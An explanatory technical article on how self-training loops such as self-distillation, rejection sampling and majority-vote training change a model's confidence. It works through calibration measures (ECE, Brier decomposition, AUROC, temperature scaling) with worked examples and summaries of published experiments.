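# How training a model on its own outputs changes its confidence: self-distillation, rejection sampling and calibration

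## Training a model on its own outputs, and what calibration means

Machine-learning models mostly learn from material that people made, such as labelled photographs, books and worked solutions to exam problems. A model can also learn from its own output. Engineers collect its predictions or let it write text, choose which outputs to keep, and train the model (or a fresh network of the same design) on them. Researchers call this self-training, self-distillation or self-improvement, depending on the details. It is now common practice with language models. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) describes training a model on its own correct solutions as a widely used method, sometimes applied as a warm-up before reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

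An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and a language model does the same for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training a model on its own outputs can change these probabilities considerably without changing which answer is most probable. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. The effect of self-training on calibration seems to depend on the training loop. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, found that image classifiers can become better calibrated when they learn from the predictions of an earlier network with the same architecture. Language models trained in superficially similar loops often become overconfident.

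*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) gives a clear example of overconfidence. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on all its answers without checking them. They ran this cycle five times, with each newly trained model answering the same questions. On a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions, accuracy hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%.

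Training did change the model's confidence, but the change was hard to see because the original model was already so overconfident, with a mean confidence of 96.3%, that there was little room for a further rise. The researchers therefore rescaled the original model's confidence to roughly match its accuracy, and applied the same rescaling to the final model. After rescaling, the final model's mean confidence was 4.9 percentage points above its accuracy. Its most confident answers had also become less reliable, with accuracy in the top fifth of questions by confidence falling from 86.7% to 80.0%. These are small effects in one small model, but a benchmark that counts only right answers would not have shown them.

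### Logits, entropy and temperature

Suppose the question is whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each answer: say 1.39 for Sydney and 0 for Canberra. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(Sydney) = e^1.39 / (e^1.39 + e^0) ≈ 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

Canberra, the correct answer, gets the remaining 0.2, so the model is wrong here. A language model performs the same calculation over its whole vocabulary for every token it produces.

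Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p · ln p

For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. With two possible answers, entropy is highest, at 0.69 nats, when they are equally likely, and zero when one is certain.

Temperature is a number T that divides the logits before the softmax. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. The odds on Sydney are 4 to 1. At T = 2 they become the square root of that, 2 to 1, so Sydney's probability falls to 0.67 and entropy rises to 0.64. At T = 0.5 they become 16 to 1, so Sydney's probability rises to 0.94 and entropy falls to 0.22. Sydney remains the most likely answer at every temperature, so changing the temperature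 doesn't change the model's accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that a higher temperature never lowers the entropy of a single distribution. They dispute the common belief that the same holds for the diversity of whole texts, which a language model builds one token at a time.

Sharpening here means any change that moves probability towards outputs the model already favoured, which lowers entropy. Lowering the temperature is the simplest way to do this, but training can also do it.

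The usual training loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ t · ln p

where t is the target probability of each answer and p is the model's. A hard target puts all its weight on one answer, as if that answer were certain. If the label is Canberra, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61; if the label is Sydney, it is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. A soft target is a full distribution, such as 0.6 for Sydney and 0.4 for Canberra.

Hard and soft targets produce different gradients, which the optimiser uses to adjust the network. For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient at each logit is the model's probability minus the target. If the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.8 and the hard target is Sydney, the gradient is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so Sydney's logit goes up, and the gradient approaches zero only as the probability approaches 1. With a soft target of 0.6, the gradient is +0.2 and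 the model's confidence goes down. With a soft target of exactly 0.8, the gradient is zero. The true capital of Australia affects the gradient only if the target includes that information.

### Measuring calibration

The standard definition of calibration comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. Out of 100 predictions at 0.8, for example, 80 should be right. The 0.8 on Sydney is therefore not evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated model gets one in five answers at that confidence wrong. Detecting miscalibration requires a large set of answers.

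The crudest summary is the overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy. For the untouched model in the trivia experiment it was 0.963 − 0.573 = 0.390. The gap has an obvious weakness, since overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids most of this by sorting the answers into bins by confidence and comparing within each bin:

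ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable because researchers choose bins differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions in each.

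The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always stating a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The score rewards both calibration and the separate ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

That separate ability is discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so lowering them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

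Four invented models make the differences concrete. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

| Confidence the model gives | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 50 answers (35 right), 0.5 on 50 (35 right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 on all 100 (70 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on 50 (45 right), 0.5 on 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
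| 0.99 on 50 (45 right), 0.8 on 50 (25 right) | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

The model that gives 0.7 to everything is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. The model that gives 0.99 and 0.8 ranks its answers as well as the model above it, but its numbers are too high. Sumit and colleagues found a pattern close to this last one. Confidence rose, while ranking, measured by AUROC, went from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within noise.

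If a model's confidence is too high or too low overall, temperature scaling can correct it with little computation. It leaves the trained network unchanged and picks the single T that minimises cross-entropy on held-out labelled examples. Guo and colleagues applied it to a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%, and accuracy did not change. They also suggest that such networks become overconfident because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training keeps raising its confidence to lower the loss further.

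Temperature scaling has limits. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the model makes no mistakes on the calibration examples, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the model totally certain of its answers. With a small calibration set, a lack of mistakes could easily be luck. Adjusting the temperature also can't, in general, fix a bad ranking of questions by confidence. It doesn't change the ranking when there are two possible answers, and when there are more, it can change the ranking slightly but not reliably for the better.

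### Reading a language model's confidence

The obvious measure of an image classifier's confidence is the probability of its top label. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so researchers have settled on five main measures of its confidence.

- Option-letter probability. The researcher prints the question with lettered choices and reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) computes it from the logits at the position where the letter belongs. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found their largest models well calibrated on this reading, though replacing one of the choices with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Some models lean towards a particular letter whatever the question, and Sumit and colleagues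 subtract each letter's average to correct for that.
- Sequence probability. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given everything before it, as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) sets out. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, so longer answers tend to score lower. Different wordings also split the probability between them: "Washington" and "George Washington" compete even though they name the same man.
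- Answer share. The model answers the same question many times, and the fraction of samples that end in a given answer serves as the confidence in it. If 14 of 20 samples end in Canberra, its share is 0.7. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups such methods as consistency-based confidence and adds the warning that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness.
- P(True). The model sees the question together with a proposed answer and judges whether the answer is true; the probability it gives to "True" is the reading. Kadavath and colleagues found that showing the model a batch of its own alternative answers first made this work better.
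- Stated percentage. The researcher asks for a number. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), for instance, requests a score from 0 to 100, which then gets divided by 100.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how much a model's measured confidence depends on the text before its answer. Kim and Kang took five open models and four question-answering datasets, kept each model's answers fixed, and changed only the preceding text when they measured token probabilities. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which removes the penalty on long answers. The same answers averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt the model had originally answered, which also asked for its confidence. The bare-question score made the model look underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, while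 the original-prompt score made it look overconfident in all 20. The original-prompt score was also better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with a mean AUROC of 0.757 compared with 0.568 for the bare question.

Saying that a model "became more confident" means little without naming the measure of confidence and the prompt. A comparison before and after self-training has to keep both the same. Different measures may not change together. Training on sampled answers directly changes the probabilities that generate those answers, so it affects sequence probability and answer share. A stated percentage may not change with them, because the model generates it with other tokens, in reply to a different request.

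### The family of loops

The teacher produces the training targets, and the student is the model that learns from them. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student or shares its architecture. Methods for training a model on its own outputs differ mainly in whether the target is soft or hard, which outputs the filter keeps, and what information the teacher has.

Soft targets come from work on classifiers. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students built identically to their teachers and were surprised to find that the students did better. Zhang and Sabuncu write the general loss as a mixture, with weight α on the true labels and 1 − α on the teacher's probabilities. In the original born-again experiments α was 0, so the students learned only from the teacher's predictions.

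Language-model loops more often use hard targets and select them with a filter. The filter may keep solutions whose final answer is correct, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning and STaR, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its successful lines of reasoning. It may instead keep the output with the best score. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) starts from best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and returns the one a scorer rates highest, and trains the model to produce such outputs without drawing n of them each time it is used. The scorer can be the model itself. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version that samples several responses, keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fine-tunes on it. A majority filter keeps whichever answer comes up most often.

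The remaining choice concerns privileged context, information such as the correct solution that the teacher is given during training but the student won't have in use. In on-policy self-distillation, as *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes it, the student writes a complete attempt at a problem. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, then processes the same attempt with the reference solution in its prompt, and its probabilities for each token become the student's targets. The method is called "on-policy" because the student learns from text it wrote itself. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists demonstrations and failed software tests as other possible context. The context can also come from the model itself, and *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) includes solutions picked by majority vote as an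 option.

| Method | Target | Filter | Information behind the target | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born-again networks | Soft | None | The true labels, through the teacher's own training | Furlanello and colleagues |
| Pseudo-labelling | Hard: the predicted label | None, or a minimum confidence | The unlabelled input | Semi-supervised classification; Sumit and colleagues cite Arazo and colleagues (2020) on its overconfidence |
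| STaR | Hard: reasoning and answer | Correctness | The question, plus the answer key | Zelikman and colleagues (2022), according to Gurung and colleagues |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Hard: a whole solution | Correctness | The question, plus the answer key | Yuan and colleagues (2023), according to Gurung and colleagues |
| Best-of-n distillation | Hard: the winning sample; or the whole best-of-n distribution | Score | The question, plus whatever the scorer measures | Sessa and colleagues gave the method its name |
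| Majority-vote training | Hard: the commonest answer | Majority | The question | Jiaxin Huang and colleagues (2022), *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* |
| On-policy self-distillation | Soft, at every token | None | The question and its reference solution | Zhao and colleagues (2026), according to *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* |

The trivia experiment had hard targets, no filter and a teacher with nothing but the question.

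In the Sydney question, the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.8 and Canberra, the correct answer, 0.2. Training on the model's own soft prediction leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training on a single unfiltered sample raises Sydney's probability four times in five and lowers it, by a larger step, the fifth time, and the steps cancel on average. A majority vote over many samples returns Sydney almost every time, so training on the result pushes the wrong answer towards certainty. Selecting samples with a scorer based on the model's own probabilities has the same effect. A correctness filter discards every sample that ends in Sydney, so the model trains only on Canberra. A teacher with the solution in its prompt will probably lean towards Canberra too.

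Majority voting and correctness filtering can therefore produce equally low entropy while concentrating probability on different answers. When the model's most common answer is correct, both methods would train the model on that answer, and the resulting distribution would not show which filter was used.

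## Why lower entropy is not the same as miscalibration

Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions with 60% confidence in each answer and gets 60% of them right. It is calibrated, with an entropy of 0.97 bits per prediction and a Brier score of 0.24. Training on its own outputs could turn it into either of two models. Model A has 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B is equally confident but still right only 60% of the time. Both have an entropy of 0.47 bits, but Model A is still calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09, while Model B is overconfident by 0.30 and has a Brier score of 0.33.

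The entropies match because entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, not on which answer is correct. Entropy equals the average cross-entropy loss that a model would have if its probabilities were accurate. Model A's actual loss is 0.47 bits, the same as its entropy, while Model B's is 1.42 bits, three times its entropy. Computing that loss, or checking calibration in any other way, requires some information about the right answers.

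### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score does distinguish the two models, and splitting it into parts shows why. Sort the answers into groups by confidence, so that group k holds a share w_k of all answers, each with confidence p_k, and a fraction q_k of them are correct. A correct answer adds (1 − p_k)² to the score and a wrong one adds p_k², so the group's average is

q_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − q_k)p_k² = (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k)

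The first term on the right is the group's miscalibration. The second is the error that would remain if the confidence matched the accuracy exactly. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives this derivation, then averages over the groups and splits the second term in two. With a for overall accuracy, the result is

Brier = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this decomposition to Murphy (1973). Despite its name, reliability is an error, so it should be small. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the confidence groups, and it should be large because it lowers the score. The table adds Model C, which is as accurate as the starting model but separates its safer answers from its guesses.

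| Model | Confidence and accuracy | Mean entropy (bits) | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 on everything, 60% right | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| A | 0.9 on everything, 90% right | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.9 on everything, 60% right | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.9 on a quarter (90% right), 0.5 on the rest (50% right) | 0.87 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

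A fall in entropy without a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has become overconfident. Model C's accuracy is still 60% and its entropy is lower, but it is perfectly calibrated. Model B, by contrast, would get a better score, 0.24, if it ignored the questions and stated 0.6 every time.

In weather forecasting, where the decomposition is common, the uncertainty term depends on how often it rains, which the forecaster can't change. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) applies the decomposition to whether a classifier's top answer is correct, so the term depends on the model's accuracy, which training can change. Model A's entire improvement is in this term. A model that is 10% confident and 10% accurate on questions with many possible answers would also score 0.09, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

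*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends this split beyond squared error to outcomes with more than two values and to all strictly proper scores, which are those a forecaster does best on by stating its real estimate. Cross-entropy is one of these scores, and Model B's loss of 1.42 bits consists of 0.97 bits of uncertainty and 0.45 bits of miscalibration.

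### Temperature shifts and lost discrimination

Model B's only fault is its temperature. Its odds are 9 to 1, and dividing its logits by 5.4 returns the odds to 1.5 to 1, which gives 60% confidence and a Brier score of 0.24. Running the starting model at a temperature of 0.18 would produce Model B's probabilities without any training.

Model C could deteriorate in a way that is harder to fix. Suppose that after further training it still gives 0.9 to a quarter of its answers and 0.5 to the rest, but changes which answers are in each group, so that 60% are right in both. Entropy, accuracy and mean confidence are unchanged, so the overconfidence gap is still zero. But resolution has fallen from 0.03 to 0, reliability has risen from 0 to 0.03, and the Brier score has risen from 0.21 to 0.27. Rescaling can at best lower the score to 0.24, by giving every answer 0.6. It can't restore the original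 score because it changes the confidence assigned to each group, not which answers are in it.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies how this affects selective classifiers, which decline to answer when their confidence is below a threshold. If a model is right 60% of the time and its confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, it could answer 60% of the questions without a mistake. Model B gives every answer the same confidence, so it would get 60% right however many questions it answered, with or without the temperature correction. In the paper's experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking.

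When there are more than two possible answers, changing the temperature can change how a model ranks questions by confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a toy example. A classifier gives one image a top probability of 0.45, with a runner-up at 0.40. It gives another image a top probability of 0.40, with the three other classes at 0.20 each. At a temperature of 0.3, these top probabilities become 0.59 and 0.77, so the order reverses. The second image gains more because its top class has no close competitor. Researchers should therefore recompute AUROC after changing the temperature, as Sumit and colleagues did.

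### Measuring change from a calibrated start

The example began with a calibrated model, but a real experiment may begin with a very overconfident one. The starting model in the trivia experiment had an ECE of 0.391, almost all of it from overconfidence. Raw ECE is misleading for such a model because almost anything that lowers its confidence looks like an improvement. Sumit and colleagues found that replacing half of the self-generated answers with reference answers lowered raw ECE by 0.072, although by their corrected measure the model had become badly underconfident.

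Their alternative was to calibrate the starting model first. They fitted a temperature (10.5 on average) on a random half of the 600 test questions, which reduced ECE on the other half to 0.074. They then divided the final model's logits by the same temperature and subtracted its accuracy from its mean confidence on that other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results to get the calibration drift, which is positive if the model has become too confident relative to its calibrated start and negative if it has become too cautious.

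The rescaling matters because the starting model's raw confidence was often close to 1, and was at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 questions. On a question with two options, dividing the logits by 10.5 turns 0.999999 into 0.79 and 0.99999999 into 0.85. If training multiplied the odds by a hundred, starting from 0.999999, the raw confidence would rise by about a millionth and the rescaled confidence by six points.

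Drift is an imperfect measure because its starting point is only roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. Like any overconfidence gap, it also misses errors that cancel out. The scrambled version of Model C would have a drift of zero, so it makes sense to report a measure of discrimination as well.

### Wordings, reasoning paths and answers

"Entropy" can refer to several different quantities when a model writes text. If each text ends in one answer, the entropy of the whole text splits exactly:

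H(text) = H(answer) + H(text, given the answer)

A model might answer a question with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%, phrasing either answer in four equally likely ways. The choice of answer contributes 0.88 bits of entropy and the choice of wording 2 bits, for a total of 2.88. If training leaves it with a single phrasing for each answer, total entropy falls to 0.88 bits. Its outputs are much less varied, but it still gives each answer as often as before, so its calibration is unchanged.

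Total entropy can also rise while answer entropy falls. Suppose training moves the answer share to 95% and also teaches the model 16 equally likely lines of reasoning for each answer. The answer entropy falls to 0.29 bits while the total rises to 4.29. The easiest figure to monitor during training is average entropy per token, which divides the total by length. A model that learns to surround its reasoning with predictable phrases will therefore have a lower average even if its answers don't change.

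In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model learns from its own attempts after a program checks the answers. In some of the trained models, average token entropy rose while the entropy of final answers fell. Someone measuring only token entropy would have concluded that these models had become less certain.

Even a fall in answer entropy is ambiguous. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports an experiment in which two small Qwen models generated 256 responses per question before and after the same kind of training. The researchers grouped the responses by final answer and found that entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions the original model almost never answered correctly. On easy questions, this could be the change from the starting model to Model A. On the hardest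 ones, it looks more like the change to Model B, since a model that rarely finds the right answer is probably concentrating on a wrong one.

Entropy can also stay level while calibration changes. In a single run of one version of their loop, Sumit and colleagues kept the entropy of the generated answers flat, but the model's multiple-choice confidence drifted to 7.3 points below its accuracy.

### When answer shares are calibrated

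Whether a higher answer share improves or worsens calibration depends on where the share starts. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those that meant the same thing. They used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and counted the model as correct if that group's answer was correct. They call agreement between confidence and accuracy semantic calibration.

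Nearly all base models, which have had only the initial training to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This held for trivia and mathematics, and for models with under a billion parameters as well as large ones. Models trained further to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In one family descended from Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones.

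The proposed explanation relies on cross-entropy loss. Suppose that when a model's favourite answer has a 70% share, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Reducing the probability of every phrasing of the answer in those cases would lower the model's loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They conjecture that ordinary training finds these improvements if they are easy to learn, which requires the model to be able to predict its own distribution of answers before it writes the first token. They tested this by training small add-on networks to predict that distribution directly from the question. Across 15 combinations of model size and response style, the models whose answer distributions were easy to predict were also better calibrated.

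The theorem is about loss on real answers. If the training answers are the model's own samples, the same adjustment does not reduce the loss, because the answer the model gives 70% probability also makes up 70% of the training data.

Base models lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step, unexpectedly becoming underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, yet its share was well below 100%. If a model's top answer has a share of 60% and is right nearly every time, training that raises the share to 90% shrinks the calibration error from about 40 percentage points to about 10. Sharpening would improve this model's calibration, at least until the top answer's share exceeded its accuracy.

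### Confidence in the model's own answers

Measured confidence can also change with how the researcher presents the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions, each with a proposed answer, and asked the models how confident they were in that answer. The researchers placed the answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. They tested all four options this way, so many of the answers in the model's turn were ones it would not have chosen.

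Confidence was higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own than when it appeared as the user's. The difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The last figure corresponds to the paper's headline "up to 26%", an average over the six models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced overconfidence but didn't remove it. Confidence in the four options, only one of which could be right, still added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, compared with between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the model's own turn.

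This could easily distort a comparison before and after self-training. To keep the answers fixed, a researcher might take the original model's answers, which it gave in its own turn, and paste them into a user message for the trained model to judge. The framing alone could then make the trained model seem about 16 points less confident on P(True), enough to hide a real increase. The 4.9-point rise in the trivia experiment doesn't have this problem, because Sumit and colleagues read confidence from the option letters, with no proposed answer in the prompt. For P(True) and stated confidence, the answer has to appear in the same turn for both models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared framings rather than models before and after self-training, so it remains unclear whether self-training increases the bias.

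## Classifiers trained on their own soft predictions

Most of the evidence that self-training can improve calibration comes from image classifiers. Furlanello and colleagues set the pattern with born-again networks, which they made as follows:

1. Train a network on labelled images until it converges.
2. Freeze it and compute the probability it gives to every class for each training image.
3. Take a network with the same architecture but new random weights, and train it to match those probabilities.
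4. Freeze the new network, make it the teacher, and repeat.

The new random weights matter because a copy of the teacher would already match its targets and learn nothing. A network trained from scratch ends up with a somewhat different function from the teacher's.

On CIFAR-100, four versions of DenseNet (a type of image network) had test errors between 16.87% and 18.25%. Students trained only on these models' soft predictions, without the labels, had errors between 16.00% and 16.95%. Adding the labels back to the loss made all four students slightly worse, though still better than their teachers. On CIFAR-10, which is easier and has ten classes, the gains were small and three of the eight students did worse than their teachers. Training further generations on CIFAR-100 helped inconsistently. One DenseNet's error went from 16.26% to 16.30% to 15.5% over three generations, while another's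 went from 16.62% to 16.44% and then up to 16.72%.

Two further experiments tested which part of the teacher's output helped. The first shuffled the probabilities of all classes except the top one, which destroyed any information about which classes resemble each other. The students still beat their teachers in all four cases, but by less. The second used only the teacher's top confidence to weight each labelled example. Two students improved, one tied and one got worse. Resemblances between classes therefore seem to explain only part of the benefit.

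"Born-Again Neural Networks" also tests the method on small language models, where it worked only if the loss included the real next words. The paper suggests this is because image teachers usually reach 100% accuracy on their training images, whereas the language models were far from fitting their training text. If that is right, the lack of a filter for wrong answers hardly matters for a born-again image classifier, because its teacher's top answer on a training image is almost always the correct label.

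### Softer targets for ambiguous images

Furlanello and colleagues measured error rates, not calibration. To see why the method might affect confidence, take the general loss that Zhang and Sabuncu use:

loss = α · CE(label, student) + (1 − α) · CE(teacher at temperature T, student)

CE is cross-entropy, which is linear in the target, so this is the same as training on a single target equal to α times the label plus (1 − α) times the teacher's prediction. The table gives invented targets for two photographs labeled "dog", one that clearly shows a dog and one that could easily be a wolf.

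| Training target | Clear photo: dog / wolf / cat | Ambiguous photo: dog / wolf / cat |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Uniform label smoothing | 0.85 / 0.075 / 0.075 | 0.85 / 0.075 / 0.075 |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 0.99 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.25 / 0.02 |
| Teacher at T = 3 | 0.75 / 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.35 / 0.15 |
| 0.6 label + 0.4 teacher at T = 3 | 0.90 / 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.14 / 0.06 |

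Training on the label alone pushes the probability of "dog" towards 1 for both photographs. The blended target lowers that limit to 0.90 for the clear photo and 0.80 for the ambiguous one. Uniform label smoothing, a common technique that takes a fixed amount of probability from the label and spreads it over the other classes, also lowers the limit, but by the same amount for every image.

A teacher that has fitted its training images gives the correct label a probability close to 1 for most of them, so its targets at T = 1 are not much softer than the labels. Zhang and Sabuncu argue that confidence still falls from one generation to the next, because training stops before the student fully reaches its target. Their argument is plausible but not proven, and it agrees with their measurements. They trained ten generations of ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-100, with α = 0 and T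 = 1 throughout. The average entropy of the predictions on the training images and the test accuracy generally increased, and the loss on the test labels fell.

Zhang and Sabuncu take the lower test cross-entropy as a sign of better calibration. A lower value is weak evidence on its own, because cross-entropy also falls when a model becomes more accurate or better at separating easy questions from hard ones.

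They then trained students from a single teacher for one generation and varied the temperature T. Raising T improved accuracy by much more than ten generations at T = 1. Test loss also improved, but got worse again at high temperatures, probably because the targets had become too unconfident. Repeated distillation therefore looks like a slow way to soften the targets, since raising T softens them directly.

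### The teacher's predictions as a prior

Zhang and Sabuncu interpret the teacher's predictions as a prior, meaning an estimate made before seeing the image's label. Suppose each image has its own true class probabilities, and its label is one draw from them. Judging by that draw alone, the best estimate for the ambiguous photo would be 100% dog. A Dirichlet prior, which is a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, has the same effect as adding some imaginary observations. If the prior is worth s observations, spread over the classes in proportions q, the most probable estimate for class c is

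(n_c + s · q_c) / (1 + s)

where n_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The blend of 0.6 label and 0.4 teacher corresponds to s = 2/3, so the teacher's opinion counts for two-thirds of a label. For the ambiguous photo, the estimate for "dog" is (1 + 2/3 × 0.5) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8, as in the table. The student network learns to produce such estimates for all the training images at once, which lets it produce them for new images that have no label.

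Uniform label smoothing corresponds to a prior that spreads its imaginary observations evenly over the classes for every image, while self-distillation corresponds to one that varies with the image. In the full derivation, each image also has its own weight, but Zhang and Sabuncu left the weights out because they found them too similar to matter at useful temperatures.

The teacher's predictions are a "prior" only loosely, because the teacher learned from the same labels that the student's loss then uses again. The interpretation explains the form of the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the teacher is uncertain about the right images. If the teacher had given the ambiguous photo a probability of 0.99 for "dog", the prior would not have helped.

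Average entropy can't show whether the softening varies between images, so Zhang and Sabuncu also measured confidence diversity, the spread across training images of the probability given to the correct class. A network that perfectly fits uniformly smoothed labels has no spread, because it gives the correct class a probability of 0.85 for every image. When they raised the teacher's temperature, average entropy kept rising, but confidence diversity levelled off at about T = 2.5, close to where the students' accuracy stopped improving. This suggests that variation between images matters, although it is only a correlation.

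### Comparisons with label smoothing

Zhang and Sabuncu ran a more direct test, holding the average amount of softening constant. They trained ResNet and DenseNet models on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species) and Tiny-ImageNet (small pictures in 200 classes), repeating each experiment five times. Label smoothing gave the correct class a target of 0.85. For self-distillation, which they ran for only one generation, they chose the teacher's temperature so that the correct class's target varied between images but averaged about 0.85.

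In all of Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments, self-distillation was more accurate than label smoothing. Both methods had lower ECE than ordinary training, and self-distillation's was generally much lower than label smoothing's. The paper presents these results as bar charts without printed values, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Zhang and Sabuncu also didn't tune any method's settings, and doing so could change the gaps between the methods.

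"Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing" also proposes Beta smoothing, which needs no separate teacher. During training, it ranks the images in each batch by the confidence of a running average of the model, and smooths the labels of the low-confidence images more. Every wrong class gets the same share, so the labels contain no information about which classes resemble each other. Beta smoothing still produced much better calibration than uniform smoothing, and it compared well with self-distillation in most of the experiments. Assigning the same varied amounts of smoothing to images at random generally gave much worse accuracy and ECE. The benefit therefore seems to depend on softening the labels of the right images, which requires a model that can identify the difficult ones to some extent.

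Distillation may improve accuracy even without an informative teacher. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, trained a ResNet-18 teacher for a single pass through CIFAR-100, and it reached only 15.48% accuracy. Learning partly from this teacher raised the accuracy of a small network, MobileNetV2, from 68.38% to 70.65%. A fully trained ResNet-18 raised it only slightly more, to 71.05%. They explain this by treating distillation as a learned form of label smoothing and noting that any teacher's predictions approach the uniform distribution at high temperatures. Their experiment measured accuracy and used different architectures for teacher and student, so it doesn't contradict the calibration results. But it suggests that a rise in accuracy after self-distillation is poor evidence that the teacher's uncertainty was informative.

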